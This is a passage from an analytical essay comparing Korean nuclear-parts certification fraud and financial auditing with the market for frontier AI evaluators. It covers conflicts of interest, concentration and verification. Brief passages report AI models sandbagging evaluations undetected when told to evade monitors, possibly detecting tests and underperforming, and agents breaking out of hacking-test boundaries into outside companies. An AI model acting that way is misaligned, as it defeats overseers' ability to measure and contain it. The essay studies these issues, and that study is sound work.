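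In an earlier case, OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI built to measure AI models. Epoch did not disclose the funding publicly until December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced a record score on the test for its o3 model. The funding became widely known only in January 2025. Epoch then acknowledged that its agreement with OpenAI had prevented earlier disclosure, and that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known who was paying.

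Epoch said OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, and that Epoch was keeping some of them back from OpenAI as a check. Nobody has shown that the funding distorted a score. But people who read about the record in December had no good way to judge it, because most didn't know that the company with the record had paid for the test and could see most of the answers. Disclosure would have given readers a reason to wait for a result on the problems OpenAI had not seen, though it would not have changed Epoch's incentives.

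### When a good name keeps an assessor honest

Assessors can reply that credibility is the only thing they have to sell. Even a dishonest client has no use for a testing firm known to be dishonest, because its certificates convince nobody. On this argument, R in the inequality is very large, perhaps large enough to outweigh the value of any single client.

Some evidence for this comes from Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *What Does Reputation Buy?*, measured the accuracy of 17 audit firms that plants had chosen under the old system. Fifteen of them reported less pollution, on average, than the back-checks found, although the gap was statistically significant for only seven. The worst were far off, but a few were about right. It is surprising that accurate firms survived in a market where most clients wanted low readings.

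More accurate auditors may even have earned more. A firm three-quarters of the way up the accuracy ranking charged about 12% more for an audit than one a quarter of the way up, though with only 17 firms, this difference could be due to chance. The same increase in accuracy was associated with 22% fewer costly penalties for the firm's clients, and this link is statistically stronger. The researchers' best explanation is that relatively clean plants hired trusted auditors so that the regulator would leave them alone. The head of the regulator had said that it knew which auditors were good and which were bad.

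So reputation can reward honesty when readers of the reports can tell good assessors from bad and some clients have good results to show. It did not make the audit market in Gujarat honest, because dirty plants could use other auditors and wanted ones with a reputation for leniency.

In the Korean cable case, concern for its reputation probably gave the tester a reason to certify falsely. The reader who mattered most was KHNP, and if Andrews-Speed is right, KHNP wanted a report that the cable had passed. A reputation for strictness would have impressed the public if people had heard of the tester, but the public didn't buy cable tests.

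AI evaluators are better placed in this respect because donors, governments and the press read their work. If these readers stopped trusting METR, it could lose far more than one developer's goodwill. A developer that is confident in its model also gains from the approval of an evaluator known to be strict, much as a clean plant in Gujarat gains from a strict auditor. But a developer that expects a bad result can choose a more lenient evaluator or skip the evaluation.

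A false certificate damages an assessor's reputation only if somebody finds out. In the inequality, p therefore multiplies R as well as S, and an assessor with a great deal to lose may still certify falsely if nobody can check its work. Gujarat's regulator could judge the auditors partly because its own inspections covered about 80% of the plants in the trial in a typical year. The public can notice when a released AI model behaves worse than an evaluator said it would, but is much less likely to catch a mistake about a model that the developer uses only internally, or about how well the developer guards against theft. If a danger is real but rare, years may pass before anyone can tell a careful evaluation from a careless one.

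Duflo and colleagues expect reputation to work better where a few firms share the market. But judging by recent American history, they think reports will not stay reliable without a regulator's oversight, even in a very concentrated market.

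## What happens when few providers do the checking

South Korea's nuclear industry was extremely concentrated at the top, but most of the false documents came from a part of the market with many providers. Concentration is the degree to which a few providers do most of the work in a market. It is an obvious possible cause of the scandal because one company bought all the reactor parts, and one designed the plants and reviewed the test reports.

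### Did concentration cause the Korean failure?

Philip Andrews-Speed, an academic quoted in Nuclear Monitor on the cable case, thinks a lack of competition caused much of the damage. He writes that KHNP and the design company, KEPCO Engineering and Construction, were both monopolists in their fields, and that KHNP had undue influence over the design company. KHNP also built the plants it owned and ran. He calls the triangle of the government and these two companies the core of Korea's "nuclear mafia", and he thinks only radical reform can fix it.

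The spread of the forgeries suggests that they didn't depend on a concentrated market. A fuse dealer can make up a certificate in any market if the buyer doesn't check it. Investigators looked into 101 companies and found bribery, limits on competition in bidding, and parts that came with false certificates or none. Thousands of bodies issued documents for Korean plants, and many different suppliers forged them. Some of the falsified qualification documents date from as early as 1996, eight years before JS Cable won its contract.

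The two views fit different frauds. It helps to ask separately how many buyers, how many testers and how many test facilities there were.

KHNP was the only buyer in Korea, which gave testers and reviewers a reason not to offend it. It also meant that no rival operator was reading the same suppliers' papers and might notice something odd. But a single buyer is also well placed to insist on good evidence. KHNP could have told every laboratory to send its results straight to KHNP, and a supplier that objected would have had no other Korean reactors to sell to. KHNP could have stopped much of the fraud but didn't, which Andrews-Speed attributes to poor governance. The industry ministry took a direct part in managing KEPCO and its subsidiaries, and many board members and senior managers were political appointees. A well-run monopoly might have caught the fake fuse certificates within a year,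 but KHNP was badly run and had no competitor to catch what it missed.

Testers were not especially scarce, and more of them would probably not have helped. JS Cable chose its own tester, so more firms like Saehan would have given it more chances to find a pliable one. The results of the 2014 audit are also hard to blame on a shortage of testers. Double testing was required, but all six state institutes had certified parts without adequate testing, so a buyer could not have avoided the problem by switching institutes.

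Few facilities could simulate a reactor accident, so Saehan had to send the cable to Canada. The laboratory there was the honest party, perhaps partly because it was a foreign firm that did not depend on KHNP for its income. But the scarcity did make the false report hard to challenge. Anyone can test a suspect fuse on a workbench, but someone who doubted the cable report would have needed fresh samples, equipment to age and irradiate them, and time in one of the few suitable chambers.

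Concentration therefore explains little about the forgeries for ordinary parts. In the cable case, the single buyer and the reviewer from the buyer's corporate group explain a good deal, while the number of testing firms explains almost nothing. This judgement is based on one country, without a comparison case.

### Why three checks can be worth little more than one

The cable went through several checks, at least on paper. Several checks are less useful if they fail for the same reason.

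Suppose three reviewers examine a product, and each misses a certain fault 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. But if all three work from the same summary, and their mistakes come from gaps in that summary, they tend to miss the fault together, and the chance that all three miss it approaches 30%.

Most real cases lie somewhere in between. Let m be the chance that one reviewer misses the fault and n the number of reviewers. Let c be the share of cases in which they all depend on the same thing and so succeed or fail together. In the remaining cases, they make their mistakes independently. The chance that everybody misses the fault is then

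c × m + (1 − c) × mⁿ

If each reviewer misses the fault 30% of the time (m) and reviewers share a source of error in 20% of cases (c), three reviewers all miss it 8.2% of the time, about three times as often as fully independent ones. Hiring seven more reviewers only lowers this to 6%, because no number of reviewers can bring it below c × m. If c is halved to 10%, three reviewers all miss the fault 5.4% of the time, slightly less often than ten reviewers do when c is 20%.

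In the cable case, c was close to 100%. KHNP's inspectors and the regulator could read the report, but the tester, the cable maker and the design company had agreed on its contents. Another reader without the Canadian laboratory's original results would have added almost nothing. The formula describes honest mistakes that may happen to coincide, whereas people who collude make theirs coincide on purpose.

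The six state institutes could all fail in the same way without colluding, because each could save time and money by skipping the double testing, and apparently each did.

### Who assesses frontier AI

The market for AI assessment isn't tiny when measured by the number of organisations in it. Andrew Freedman heads Fathom, a non-profit that has pushed for laws on independent verification of AI companies. He told NPR that the market consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. The table lists some of the best known, including the government institutes in Britain and the United States.

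| Assessor | Type | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Non-profit | Tests models for dangerous abilities and examines how developers monitor them |
| Apollo Research | Non-profit | Looks for models that secretly work against their developers' intentions |
| Transluce | Non-profit | Studies model behaviour and looks for gaps in developers' own evaluations |
| Redwood Research | Non-profit | Studies the risk that people lose control of AI systems |
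| Irregular | Company | Tests models' hacking abilities |
| Vals AI | Start-up | Builds tests of how well models do professional tasks |
| AI Security Institute (AISI) | British government | Tests hacking abilities, safeguards and alignment |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | US government | Tests models before their release |

Alignment, in this field, means whether a model does what its developers intend.

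Several of these organisations have recently begun working inside a developer. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a pilot review, from 21 July to 11 August 2026, of its system for monitoring AI agents (CNA, *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*). In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for doing well). Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. The blogger Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo is sending a team of six for four months.

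METR has taken part in the Hugging Face review, the pilot and the new programme, all at OpenAI within half a year. It may well be the best choice each time, and its staff will understand OpenAI's systems better with every visit. But if METR has a habit of overlooking something, it will probably overlook it all three times.

### Counting the assessors in system cards

When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, which describes the model's abilities, its risks and the tests it went through. The outside assessors named in these cards give a rough idea of whom a developer relies on.

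OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes work by at least three outside organisations. AISI and Apollo evaluated the model's alignment. AISI also examined monitorability, roughly how well people can detect misbehaviour by watching the model's reasoning and actions. Gray Swan, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, worked with OpenAI to test how the model handles malicious instructions hidden in material it reads.

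OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out two months later. It covers two models, and GPT-6.2 Astra is the more capable one. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi picks out AISI and Irregular as outside evaluators for hacking, and SecureBio and Sequitur Research for biology. The biology section also includes the views of two individual experts.

| Subject | Outside assessors | Card |
|---|---|---|
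| Alignment | AISI, Apollo Research | GPT-6 Astra |
| Monitorability | AISI | GPT-6 Astra |
| Hidden malicious instructions | Gray Swan | GPT-6 Astra |
| Hacking | AISI, Irregular | GPT-6.2 |
| Biology | SecureBio, Sequitur Research | GPT-6.2 |

The six organisations named across the two cards mostly can't replace each other. SecureBio's biologists, for example, won't notice if Irregular misjudges a model's hacking skills. OpenAI had one or two outside assessors for each subject in the table, and AISI was among them in three of the five. If AISI lost its funding or fell out with OpenAI, there would be less outside testing in all three subjects at once. Counting organisations therefore makes the market look less concentrated than it is, much as counting Korean testing firms would have hidden how few could run the accident test.

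A tally of OpenAI's cards cannot show whether Anthropic and Google depend on the same few assessors. If they do, one assessor's mistake could affect most of the leading models. If each developer uses its own assessors, mistakes should spread less, but readers will find it harder to compare results across companies.

An assessor's name in a card also doesn't show how much work the assessor did, so a tally of named assessors would count a short assessment and a longer one equally. NPR reports that SecureBio had agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test GPT-6 Astra and received four. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment as a result. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio had more time with the next model. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that it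 got access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release.

The extra time seems to have been useful. With some of the safeguards turned off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused one set of dangerous requests. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused all of them. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the public was probably not about to get an unprotected model. Still, SecureBio found a weakness in one layer of protection and OpenAI fixed it before release, a benefit that can't be seen by counting the evaluators named.

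An assessor may also have tested something other than the final product. AISI found a way round the safeguards of GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but AISI could not properly check the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). A reader who knew only that a respected government institute had tested the model might have assumed it had also checked the fix.

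### Faults that AI assessors can share

AI assessors with different staff and funders can still make the same mistake, because they are testing the same model. For example, evaluators told NPR they are concerned about models that become aware of being tested and change their behaviour to pass. If a model behaves well whenever it seems to be under evaluation, hiring another evaluator may do little to reveal how it behaves the rest of the time.

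OpenAI's own results give some reason for concern. The company reported that when its researchers told GPT-6 Astra to evade their monitors, the model could deliberately do badly in evaluations without detection. The experiment doesn't show that the model tends to do this without being told to. According to the later card, which Zvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor.

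The outside biology results for GPT-6.2 Astra disagreed. Sequitur found large improvements over the earlier model, SecureBio found both gains and losses, and the two experts thought the model was weak at coming up with threats. OpenAI's own tests showed little change. Zvi's best guess is that the model detected that it was being evaluated and underperformed, deliberately or not. A more mundane explanation is that the tests measured different things. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that Sequitur tested how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model could carry out on its own. A model can get better at this without getting better at answering questions.

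The disagreement is mildly reassuring, because assessors who all had the same blind spot on every question should have produced more similar results. With one biology assessor instead of two, readers would have seen either the large improvement or the mixed result, and would have had less reason to suspect they were missing something.

Irregular's and AISI's hacking results are also compatible if GPT-6 Astra was already very good. Irregular's results show no improvement from that model to GPT-6.2 Astra, while AISI places the newer model at the frontier. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that both models solved a simulated company network, the institute's hardest so far. Compatible results from two assessors with separate tests are better evidence than the same test run twice.

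Assessors can also share a source of information. The four organisations with new agreements at OpenAI rely on the company for versions of the model, training data, documents and conversations with its researchers. If OpenAI gave them all the same incomplete records, even by accident, four honest reports could contain the same gap. Apollo's terms partly address this. Zvi reports that Apollo may publish what OpenAI's employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. That would warn readers about gaps Apollo knew of, but not about records it had never heard of.

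Developers can also share an assessor and its faults. Models from Meta and Google both reached outside companies during hacking tests that the developers ran with the same vendor, Irregular. Such tests should never touch a company that hasn't agreed to take part. This failure didn't involve fraud, since nobody turned a bad result into a good one. But using the same vendor exposed Meta and Google to the same weakness, even though they are rivals with separate safety programmes and an outsider might have expected their mistakes to be independent.

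A different vendor might not have done better. ITPro describes a wave of similar admissions after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so developers and testers across the industry may have underestimated how hard it is to contain a capable model. When clients share a vendor, one repair can protect several of them after an incident, but they all have the fault until somebody notices it.

### Would more competition help?

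More assessors would give developers a replacement if one failed, and could bring different methods to the same question. But when the company under assessment picks its assessor, more competition also makes it easier to find a lenient one. In the inequality for a false pass, this competition can raise what an assessor gains by pleasing its client.

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl compares a future market of AI auditors to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crash. Banks bundled loans and paid an agency to rate the bundle's safety. If one agency wouldn't give the top rating, he writes, the bank went to a more compliant competitor. An agency that refused would have lost business at once, while any penalty for bad ratings was years away. Scholl is arguing against a particular proposal for licensed AI auditors and picks the example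 that best suits his case, but there is more systematic evidence on ratings.

Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, studied the ratings of ordinary company bonds. Standard & Poor's and Moody's had long dominated this market, and regulators and legislators had called for more competition. Then a third agency, Fitch, grew into a serious rival, more so in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn used these differences to see what happened to the two older agencies' ratings where Fitch gained market share.

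Where Fitch had a larger market share, Standard & Poor's and Moody's gave higher ratings. Those ratings were less closely correlated with the interest rates that investors demanded, and they were worse predictors of which companies would fail to repay. One explanation is that a good reputation is worth less to an agency when rivals will take a share of future business anyway, so the agency has less reason to protect it.

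However, Fitch may have gained market share in industries that were already different. Bae, Kang and Wang's *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) found no relation between Fitch's market share and rating levels after accounting for unobserved differences between industries. So the evidence from company bonds gives reason to doubt that competition improves ratings, but it doesn't establish that competition makes them worse.

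Research on financial auditors is also mixed. Four large firms audit most big American companies, and regulators worry that clients have too little choice. *Does a Lack of Choice Lead to Lower Quality?* (Newton, Wang and Wilkins, 2013) compared local audit markets across the United States and found that companies in more competitive markets were more likely to have to correct their published accounts later, which suggests that their auditors had let more errors through. By contrast, *Audit Market Concentration and Auditor Tolerance for Earnings Management* (Boone, Khurana and Raman, 2012), which used a different measure, found that auditors in more concentrated markets were more tolerant of clients that used accounting adjustments to reach a profit target.

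Both results could be true. An auditor with many rivals may give in to a client for fear of losing it, while one with few rivals may become complacent because it doesn't have that fear. Both studies compare places that differ in many other ways, so neither shows what would happen if a regulator added three new firms to a market.

In a concentrated market, authorities may also be reluctant to punish a firm they can't replace. Scholl notes that governments have avoided putting large accounting firms out of business, for fear of further consolidation. The accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, faced a fine of just $745,000. The same reluctance may explain why KHNP banned some of its suppliers only briefly. A developer or regulator with only one capable assessor for some danger will find it hard to suspend that assessor after a serious mistake.

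Random assignment would stop clients from shopping around for an auditor. Scholl objects that it would also remove the reward for outperforming rivals, and so the incentive to improve the science of measuring AI safety. That would be true if every auditor got the same number of assignments and the same fee regardless of quality. But the Gujarat trial combined random assignment with a bonus for accuracy, and an AI scheme could do the same wherever somebody can measure accuracy.

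Brundage and colleagues want the number of AI auditors to grow quickly without a loss of quality. They suggest that organisations that lack some of the necessary expertise could use subcontractors or form consortia. Subcontracting makes sense in a field of specialists, but it is also how Saehan came to put its name to tests it could not run itself. To guard against this, the subcontractor would need to publish its own findings, or at least send them to someone other than the lead auditor and the client.

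New assessors also face practical barriers. CNA reports that AI companies worry about evaluators carrying secrets to a competitor, which gives them a reason to admit only a few organisations they already trust. Dave Kasten of the non-profit Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice of a test before a release. A group that has worked with the developer before can start on the first day, while a newcomer may spend much of that time learning how to use the access.

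A newcomer may also be easier to influence than an established assessor such as METR, because a start-up that badly needs its first well-known client has less to lose and more to gain from that client's approval. The market may still need newcomers, especially in subjects where a developer now relies on a single outside assessor. They will add the most if they build their own tests and get their assignments from someone other than the developer.

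## Staff and owners with ties to both sides

Saehan, the firm that helped turn failed cable tests into passes, had close ties to KEPCO Engineering and Construction, the design company that reviewed its reports. Saehan's top officials and investors included current and former employees of the design company or their relatives, according to an August 2013 New York Times article reposted by The Himalayan Voice. A reviewer who rejected a Saehan report could therefore have cost a colleague, a former boss or a relative money.

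Independence rules usually require the assessor to be separate from the maker. Here the reported ties were between the assessor and the reviewer, so a rule barring JS Cable from owning part of Saehan would not have covered them. The design company's review was the main check on Saehan's honesty, and people at both companies had an interest in Saehan's profits.

The article gives no names or percentages and doesn't say whether any of the investors worked on the cable review, so it doesn't show that the shareholdings caused the fraud. The alleged bribes to officials at the design company would hardly have been necessary if those officials already had a large stake in Saehan. If KHNP did order the design company to hide the failures, a reviewer with no stake might have given in too.

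Saehan was part of a wider pattern. According to industry data submitted to the National Assembly, senior retirees from KHNP and the design company had over the years taken jobs with parts suppliers and testing companies, or invested in them. So at least some of this information was available to anyone with the authority to ask for it.

Some of these moves may have had an innocent reason. South Korea had a single plant designer, so many of the engineers who knew how to qualify a cable had probably worked there. A testing firm that refused to hire them might have struggled to find anyone competent. That could explain why former employees of the design company worked at Saehan, but not why current employees had money in it.

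### How a personal tie can affect a judgement

Ownership is the easiest tie to measure in money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer owns 10% of a testing firm that makes $500,000 a year from nuclear work. If rejecting one report would end that work, the rejection would cost the reviewer $50,000 a year. That gives the reviewer a reason to approve the report without a bribe that investigators could find. The reviewer can end the conflict by selling the shares, if there is a buyer.

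A reviewer who sells shares in a firm to his wife still has a conflict of interest. He can benefit as much from her shares as from his own, without his name appearing on the share register. Family ties also add loyalty, since few people want to write a report that puts a brother's firm out of business.

The influence of past employment is harder to see. A reviewer may give a former colleague's report the benefit of the doubt, or be reluctant to question a former boss. The New York Times article describes a culture in which people often put personal ties ahead of regulations, and shared schools and home towns strengthened the links between companies. But a former insider also knows where the weak points are, and may ask questions that a stranger would not think of.

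The hope of a future job with the client is the hardest tie to detect, because nothing has happened yet when the engineer makes his judgement. He can declare shares, relatives and former employers on a form, but he could hardly declare a wish to work for the client in two years' time, and he may not have admitted that wish to himself.

All these ties make a reviewer more likely to miss, or deliberately ignore, the same fault as the assessor. In the formula for several reviewers, they raise c, the share of cases in which everyone succeeds or fails together.

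### The three-year employment ban

In June 2013, KHNP, the design company and two other state-financed nuclear companies promised to ban all their employees from buying shares in suppliers or working for them after retirement. The government promised new laws to keep retirees of KHNP and the design company out of testing agencies as well as suppliers. The law that followed, the *Act on the Control and Supervision on Nuclear Power Suppliers, etc* (2014), took effect in mid-2015. It is narrower than those promises in some ways and broader in others.

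The Act applies to state companies that generate nuclear power or do related work such as designing plants. Their executives, and employees designated by presidential decree, must register their property. For three years after retiring, they may not take a job at an institution closely related to the affairs of their former department or company.

The Act also penalises a supplier that hires a barred retiree. The supplier can lose its registration or its right to bid, and the industry minister can fine it up to 500 million won (a little under $500,000) or three times the profit from the offence, whichever is more. This is sensible, because a supplier with contracts to lose is easier to deter than a retired engineer who has already collected his pension.

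The rule on shares covers more people than the rule on jobs. It forbids every executive and employee of these state companies to invest in a private company closely related to their duties. It also applies to the "interested persons" listed in Korea's Public Service Ethics Act, mainly spouses, parents and children. If this rule had been in force and obeyed, neither a design company employee who reviewed test reports nor his wife could have held shares in Saehan.

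The gaps matter more for jobs:

- Employees below the ranks in the decree may leave for a supplier the next day. The companies' own promise in 2013 had covered everyone.
- The ban works in one direction. It restricts people who leave the state companies, and the Act has no matching rule for a tester who goes to work for the design company and then reviews his old firm's reports.
- The penalties for hiring a barred retiree apply to companies that supply goods or services to the state companies. JS Cable chose Saehan, so it is unclear whether a testing firm in Saehan's position would count, though the ban on the retiree could still apply.
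- The Act doesn't cover the regulator's staff, who come under other laws. An MIT Technology Review article that Green quotes mentions accusations of revolving-door appointments at the regulator too.

The Act defers to the Public Service Ethics Act on anything it doesn't settle itself. The Ministry of Personnel Management explains that law in a notice to retiring officials. Despite the ban, an official may take a job with a restricted employer if an ethics committee clears it first. To close a loophole, the law also counts outside directors and advisers as employees if they regularly help the company, whatever their title or contract.

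In 2020, five years after the Act took effect, the authorities still thought retirees' new jobs could distort contracts. The Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission recommended that 18 public energy bodies, including KHNP, stop giving direct contracts to companies that employ their retired executives. The restriction would last two years, according to Moon's *KEPCO, KHNP Retirees' Employment Companies Banned from Private Contracts for 2 Years*. The buyer awards a direct contract without competitive bidding, so a friend inside the buyer is especially useful to a supplier. But this rule wouldn't have affected Saehan either if its contract was with the cable maker.

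### Three officials who went back to work

The employment ban covers people who go to work for another employer. In October 2014 a lawmaker, Chun Soon-ok, revealed that three senior officials had returned to the design company itself. They had resigned the year before, after the scandal over its role in letting faulty parts into the plants. One was back within two months and the other two within nine, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nuclear fraud figures back on job*. Green writes that officials had been fired and then rehired, but Chun, who found the cases in a company document, said they had resigned.

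All three had worked there for more than 30 years. One had been acting chief executive for four months after the company's head stepped down in June 2013, and now worked in public relations. They returned as contract workers on 50 to 60 million won a year, down from as much as 180 million. The newspaper doesn't say that any of them was involved in the false reports, so the headline's "nuclear fraud figures" may be unfair to them. They may have resigned only because the public wanted somebody to take responsibility.

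Even so, the rehiring may have affected people who stayed. If employees see that senior colleagues who resign over a scandal are rehired within months, they will expect a smaller S, the penalty for exposure in the inequality for a false pass. The penalty was still real, given a pay cut of around two-thirds. But a company that wants its staff to fear the consequences of a false report shouldn't rehire people so soon after they resign over one.

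### Does the hope of a job make people lenient?

The best evidence on this comes from finance, and it points in two directions.

Credit analysts at rating agencies often leave to work for companies they have rated. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) examines the ratings these analysts gave their future employers before switching jobs. Because a company might deserve a high rating, the paper compares each rating with those that other agencies gave the same company. The departing analysts had become more generous than the other agencies to their future employers, but not to the other companies they rated.

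That last result shows that these analysts were not simply optimists, who would have been generous to everyone. One could still argue that an analyst who sincerely admires a company is more likely to want to work there. But the inflated ratings also became less informative when measured against the market's view of the company's credit, which suggests that any such admiration clouded the analysts' judgement.

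DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015), by contrast, found that lawyers at the SEC, the American regulator of financial markets, tended to get tougher outcomes if they later moved to private law firms. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* followed the careers of more than 300 SEC lawyers who had worked on cases of misleading accounts. SEC lawyers often move to private firms, and one who hopes to do so might go easy on companies to make friends, or be tough to show a future employer how good he is. On the whole, the results fitted the second explanation.

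The two studies are compatible because the future employers wanted different things. The analysts joined companies they had rated, which had benefited directly from good ratings. The lawyers mostly joined law firms, which sell the ability to handle a tough regulator and so have little use for someone known for being lenient at the SEC.

An AI evaluator who hopes to join a developer could be in either position. As with the rating analysts, the prospective employer is the party being assessed, and it would benefit from a gentle report on its new model. But a developer's safety team hires people to find dangerous behaviour before anyone else does, so a record of finding it is a strong qualification. The evaluator's incentive may depend largely on whether the safety team or the people responsible for the launch have more say over hiring. Nobody has yet done a study like these two on AI evaluators,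 and there are so few evaluators that a clear result would be hard to get.

### People who have worked on both sides in AI

Several people who built up outside assessment of AI used to work for developers. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, came from OpenAI. Paul Christiano led alignment research there before he founded the organisation that METR grew out of, and in 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became chief scientist at Britain's AISI. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, went the other way and joined Anthropic in 2025.

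None of these moves is evidence of a biased assessment. For years, only a few companies were building the most capable models, so people who wanted to learn how such models go wrong had few other places to work. Some people also leave a developer because they think it is careless, and they may be stricter with it than someone who never worked there.

The ties are still worth recording, since readers of a report can't allow for ties they don't know about. They may also become more common now that some evaluators work inside the developers. This closer access makes the assessments better, but it also makes job offers more likely, because after months of working together the developer will know which evaluators it would like to hire and the evaluators will know whether they would like to stay.

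Brundage and colleagues want public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes, and cooling-off periods for people who move in either direction between an auditor and a company it audits. Brundage himself worked at OpenAI for years before he founded AVERI, a non-profit that promotes AI auditing.

The paper proposes stricter rules for audits that make stronger claims. For a limited audit, which takes a few weeks and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor, ordinary disclosure of conflicts of interest would be enough. Cooling-off periods would start at the next level, where auditors spend months gathering their own evidence. This makes some sense, because readers will put more trust in the deeper audit. But the limited audit is the kind developers can already get, and when an auditor has to rely on much of what the company says, it matters a good deal whether he is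 inclined to believe the company. I would not treat disclosure as optional at any level, and the AEF-1 standard requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts, including financial dependence.

### Shares in the company under assessment

AI companies often pay their staff partly in shares, which people may keep when they leave. Brundage and colleagues write that many frontier AI experts hold equity in frontier AI companies. They recommend that people who lead an audit hold no direct equity in the company they audit, but would allow others on the team to hold it if they disclose it.

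The paper distinguishes direct ownership of a company from indirect ownership, such as through a fund that holds its shares. Hypothetical numbers show why. If a critical report delayed a product and lowered the developer's value by 2%, a former employee with $2 million of its shares would lose $40,000, while someone with $100,000 in an index fund that has 1% of its money in the developer would lose $20. A rule that treated both holdings as conflicts would exclude almost anyone with a pension.

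The usual remedy is to sell the shares, but many frontier AI companies are still private, so a former employee may not be able to sell at short notice. Putting the shares in a trust would not help much, because the owner would still know what was in it. For some people, the only remedy is not to lead audits of that company until they can sell.

An assessor who owns shares in a competitor could be biased the other way. A former OpenAI employee with OpenAI shares, for example, might gain from a harsh report on Anthropic. The recommended ban covers only the company under audit, so assessors would have to disclose shares in its competitors. Disclosure may be enough if one report barely affects a rival's value, but an assessor who works on several developers' models could be tempted to be lenient in one report and harsh in another in the same month.

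Readers learn from a disclosure that a conflict exists, but not how much it affected the result, as with OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath. A register of shareholdings would have the same weakness. It could still have helped in the Korean case if it had reached someone outside the corporate group, because the stakes held by the reviewer's employees would have been a reason to have someone else review Saehan's reports.

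### What a strict ban would cost

Banning everyone with a tie would leave few people to do the work, though how few depends on the ban's design. Suppose 60 people are qualified to lead an audit for some danger, and 36 of them have left one of three developers in the past three years, 12 from each. A three-year ban on auditing any developer would leave 24 people. A three-year ban on auditing only their former employer would leave 48 for each audit. A one-year ban on auditing any developer would also leave 48, if people left at a steady rate.

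Of the last two options, the ban limited to the former employer seems better. It keeps people from auditing their former colleagues for the full three years, and friendship and old loyalties are most likely to affect those audits. The general ban would stop a recent OpenAI employee from auditing Google, where the conflict is usually weaker, but would let them audit OpenAI after twelve months.

If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many experts, Brundage and colleagues also suggest that a recent employee of a developer could work as a subcontractor on one narrow technical question while somebody else leads the audit. For example, a former security engineer could examine how well the company protects its models from theft without deciding the report's overall conclusions about the company.

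The paper acknowledges that a lead auditor could be a front for a subcontractor that does all the real work. It suggests that lead auditors should sign their findings, a requirement that has improved results in financial auditing. Signing gives the lead auditor a reason to read the work properly. But the cable report was false even though Saehan's name was on the cover. A signature will help only if the signatory knows enough to question the specialist and has something to lose if the findings are false.

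Bans on moving from an assessor to a developer have another drawback, which is that they may discourage young researchers from joining evaluators. Developers are among the main employers in the field, and researchers may not want to give up those jobs for three years after leaving an evaluator. The evaluators would then lose good people before any conflict had arisen. The results on rating analysts suggest a narrower rule, since those analysts favoured only their future employers. Researchers could join any developer except those they had assessed in the past year or so.

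An evaluator probably could not impose a cooling-off period on its own staff in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, because the law there generally voids contracts that stop employees from taking a new job. Enforcing one would require a statute, perhaps one that penalizes the hiring company, as in Korea. Until there is such a statute, when an employee leaves for a developer they have assessed, the evaluator could at least have a colleague review that employee's last few assessments. This would not restrict anyone's career, and it would cover the last reports before a departure, where the rating analysts' bias showed up.

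## How to check that an attestation is true

Even an honest, independent assessor can be wrong, and a dishonest one can write a convincing report. Checking whether a report is true requires comparing it with something its author doesn't control, such as the original document in another organization's files, the part itself or a second run of the test. South Korea did this on a very large scale after 2012.

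### How Korea reviewed 290,000 documents

Reviewers began with a list of the documents for parts bought over the previous ten years and the body named on each document. They visited those bodies, asked for the originals and compared them with the copies in the plants' files. If a document was false, the plant could replace the part, retest it, or throw it away if it was still in a storeroom.

Much of this work fell to KHNP, whose own staff were under suspicion. The regulator assessed KHNP's investigation by checking a sample of it, according to a talk by a representative of KINS, the regulator's technical institute, summarised in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Proceedings of the 2018 Committee on Nuclear Regulatory Activities/Multinational Design Evaluation Programme* (2019). In October 2013 the government also brought in Lloyd's Register, a British inspection company, to review certificates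 over two years, but it was to work with KHNP, according to the trade news service Industrial Info Resources.

Leaving KHNP out would have been hard because it had the purchase files. But whoever lists the documents can omit a certificate, and then nobody will visit its issuer. It would be safer to start from the parts installed in the plant and ask for the papers for each one.

Comparing certificates with the originals was a good way to find most of the forgeries. Kim writes that forgers mostly reused an old document and changed the test result. Such a forgery can look perfect because nearly all of it is genuine, but it won't match the issuer's file. Reuse may also show up in the buyer's own records, for example as two certificates with the same serial number, which a computer could find before anyone called the issuer.

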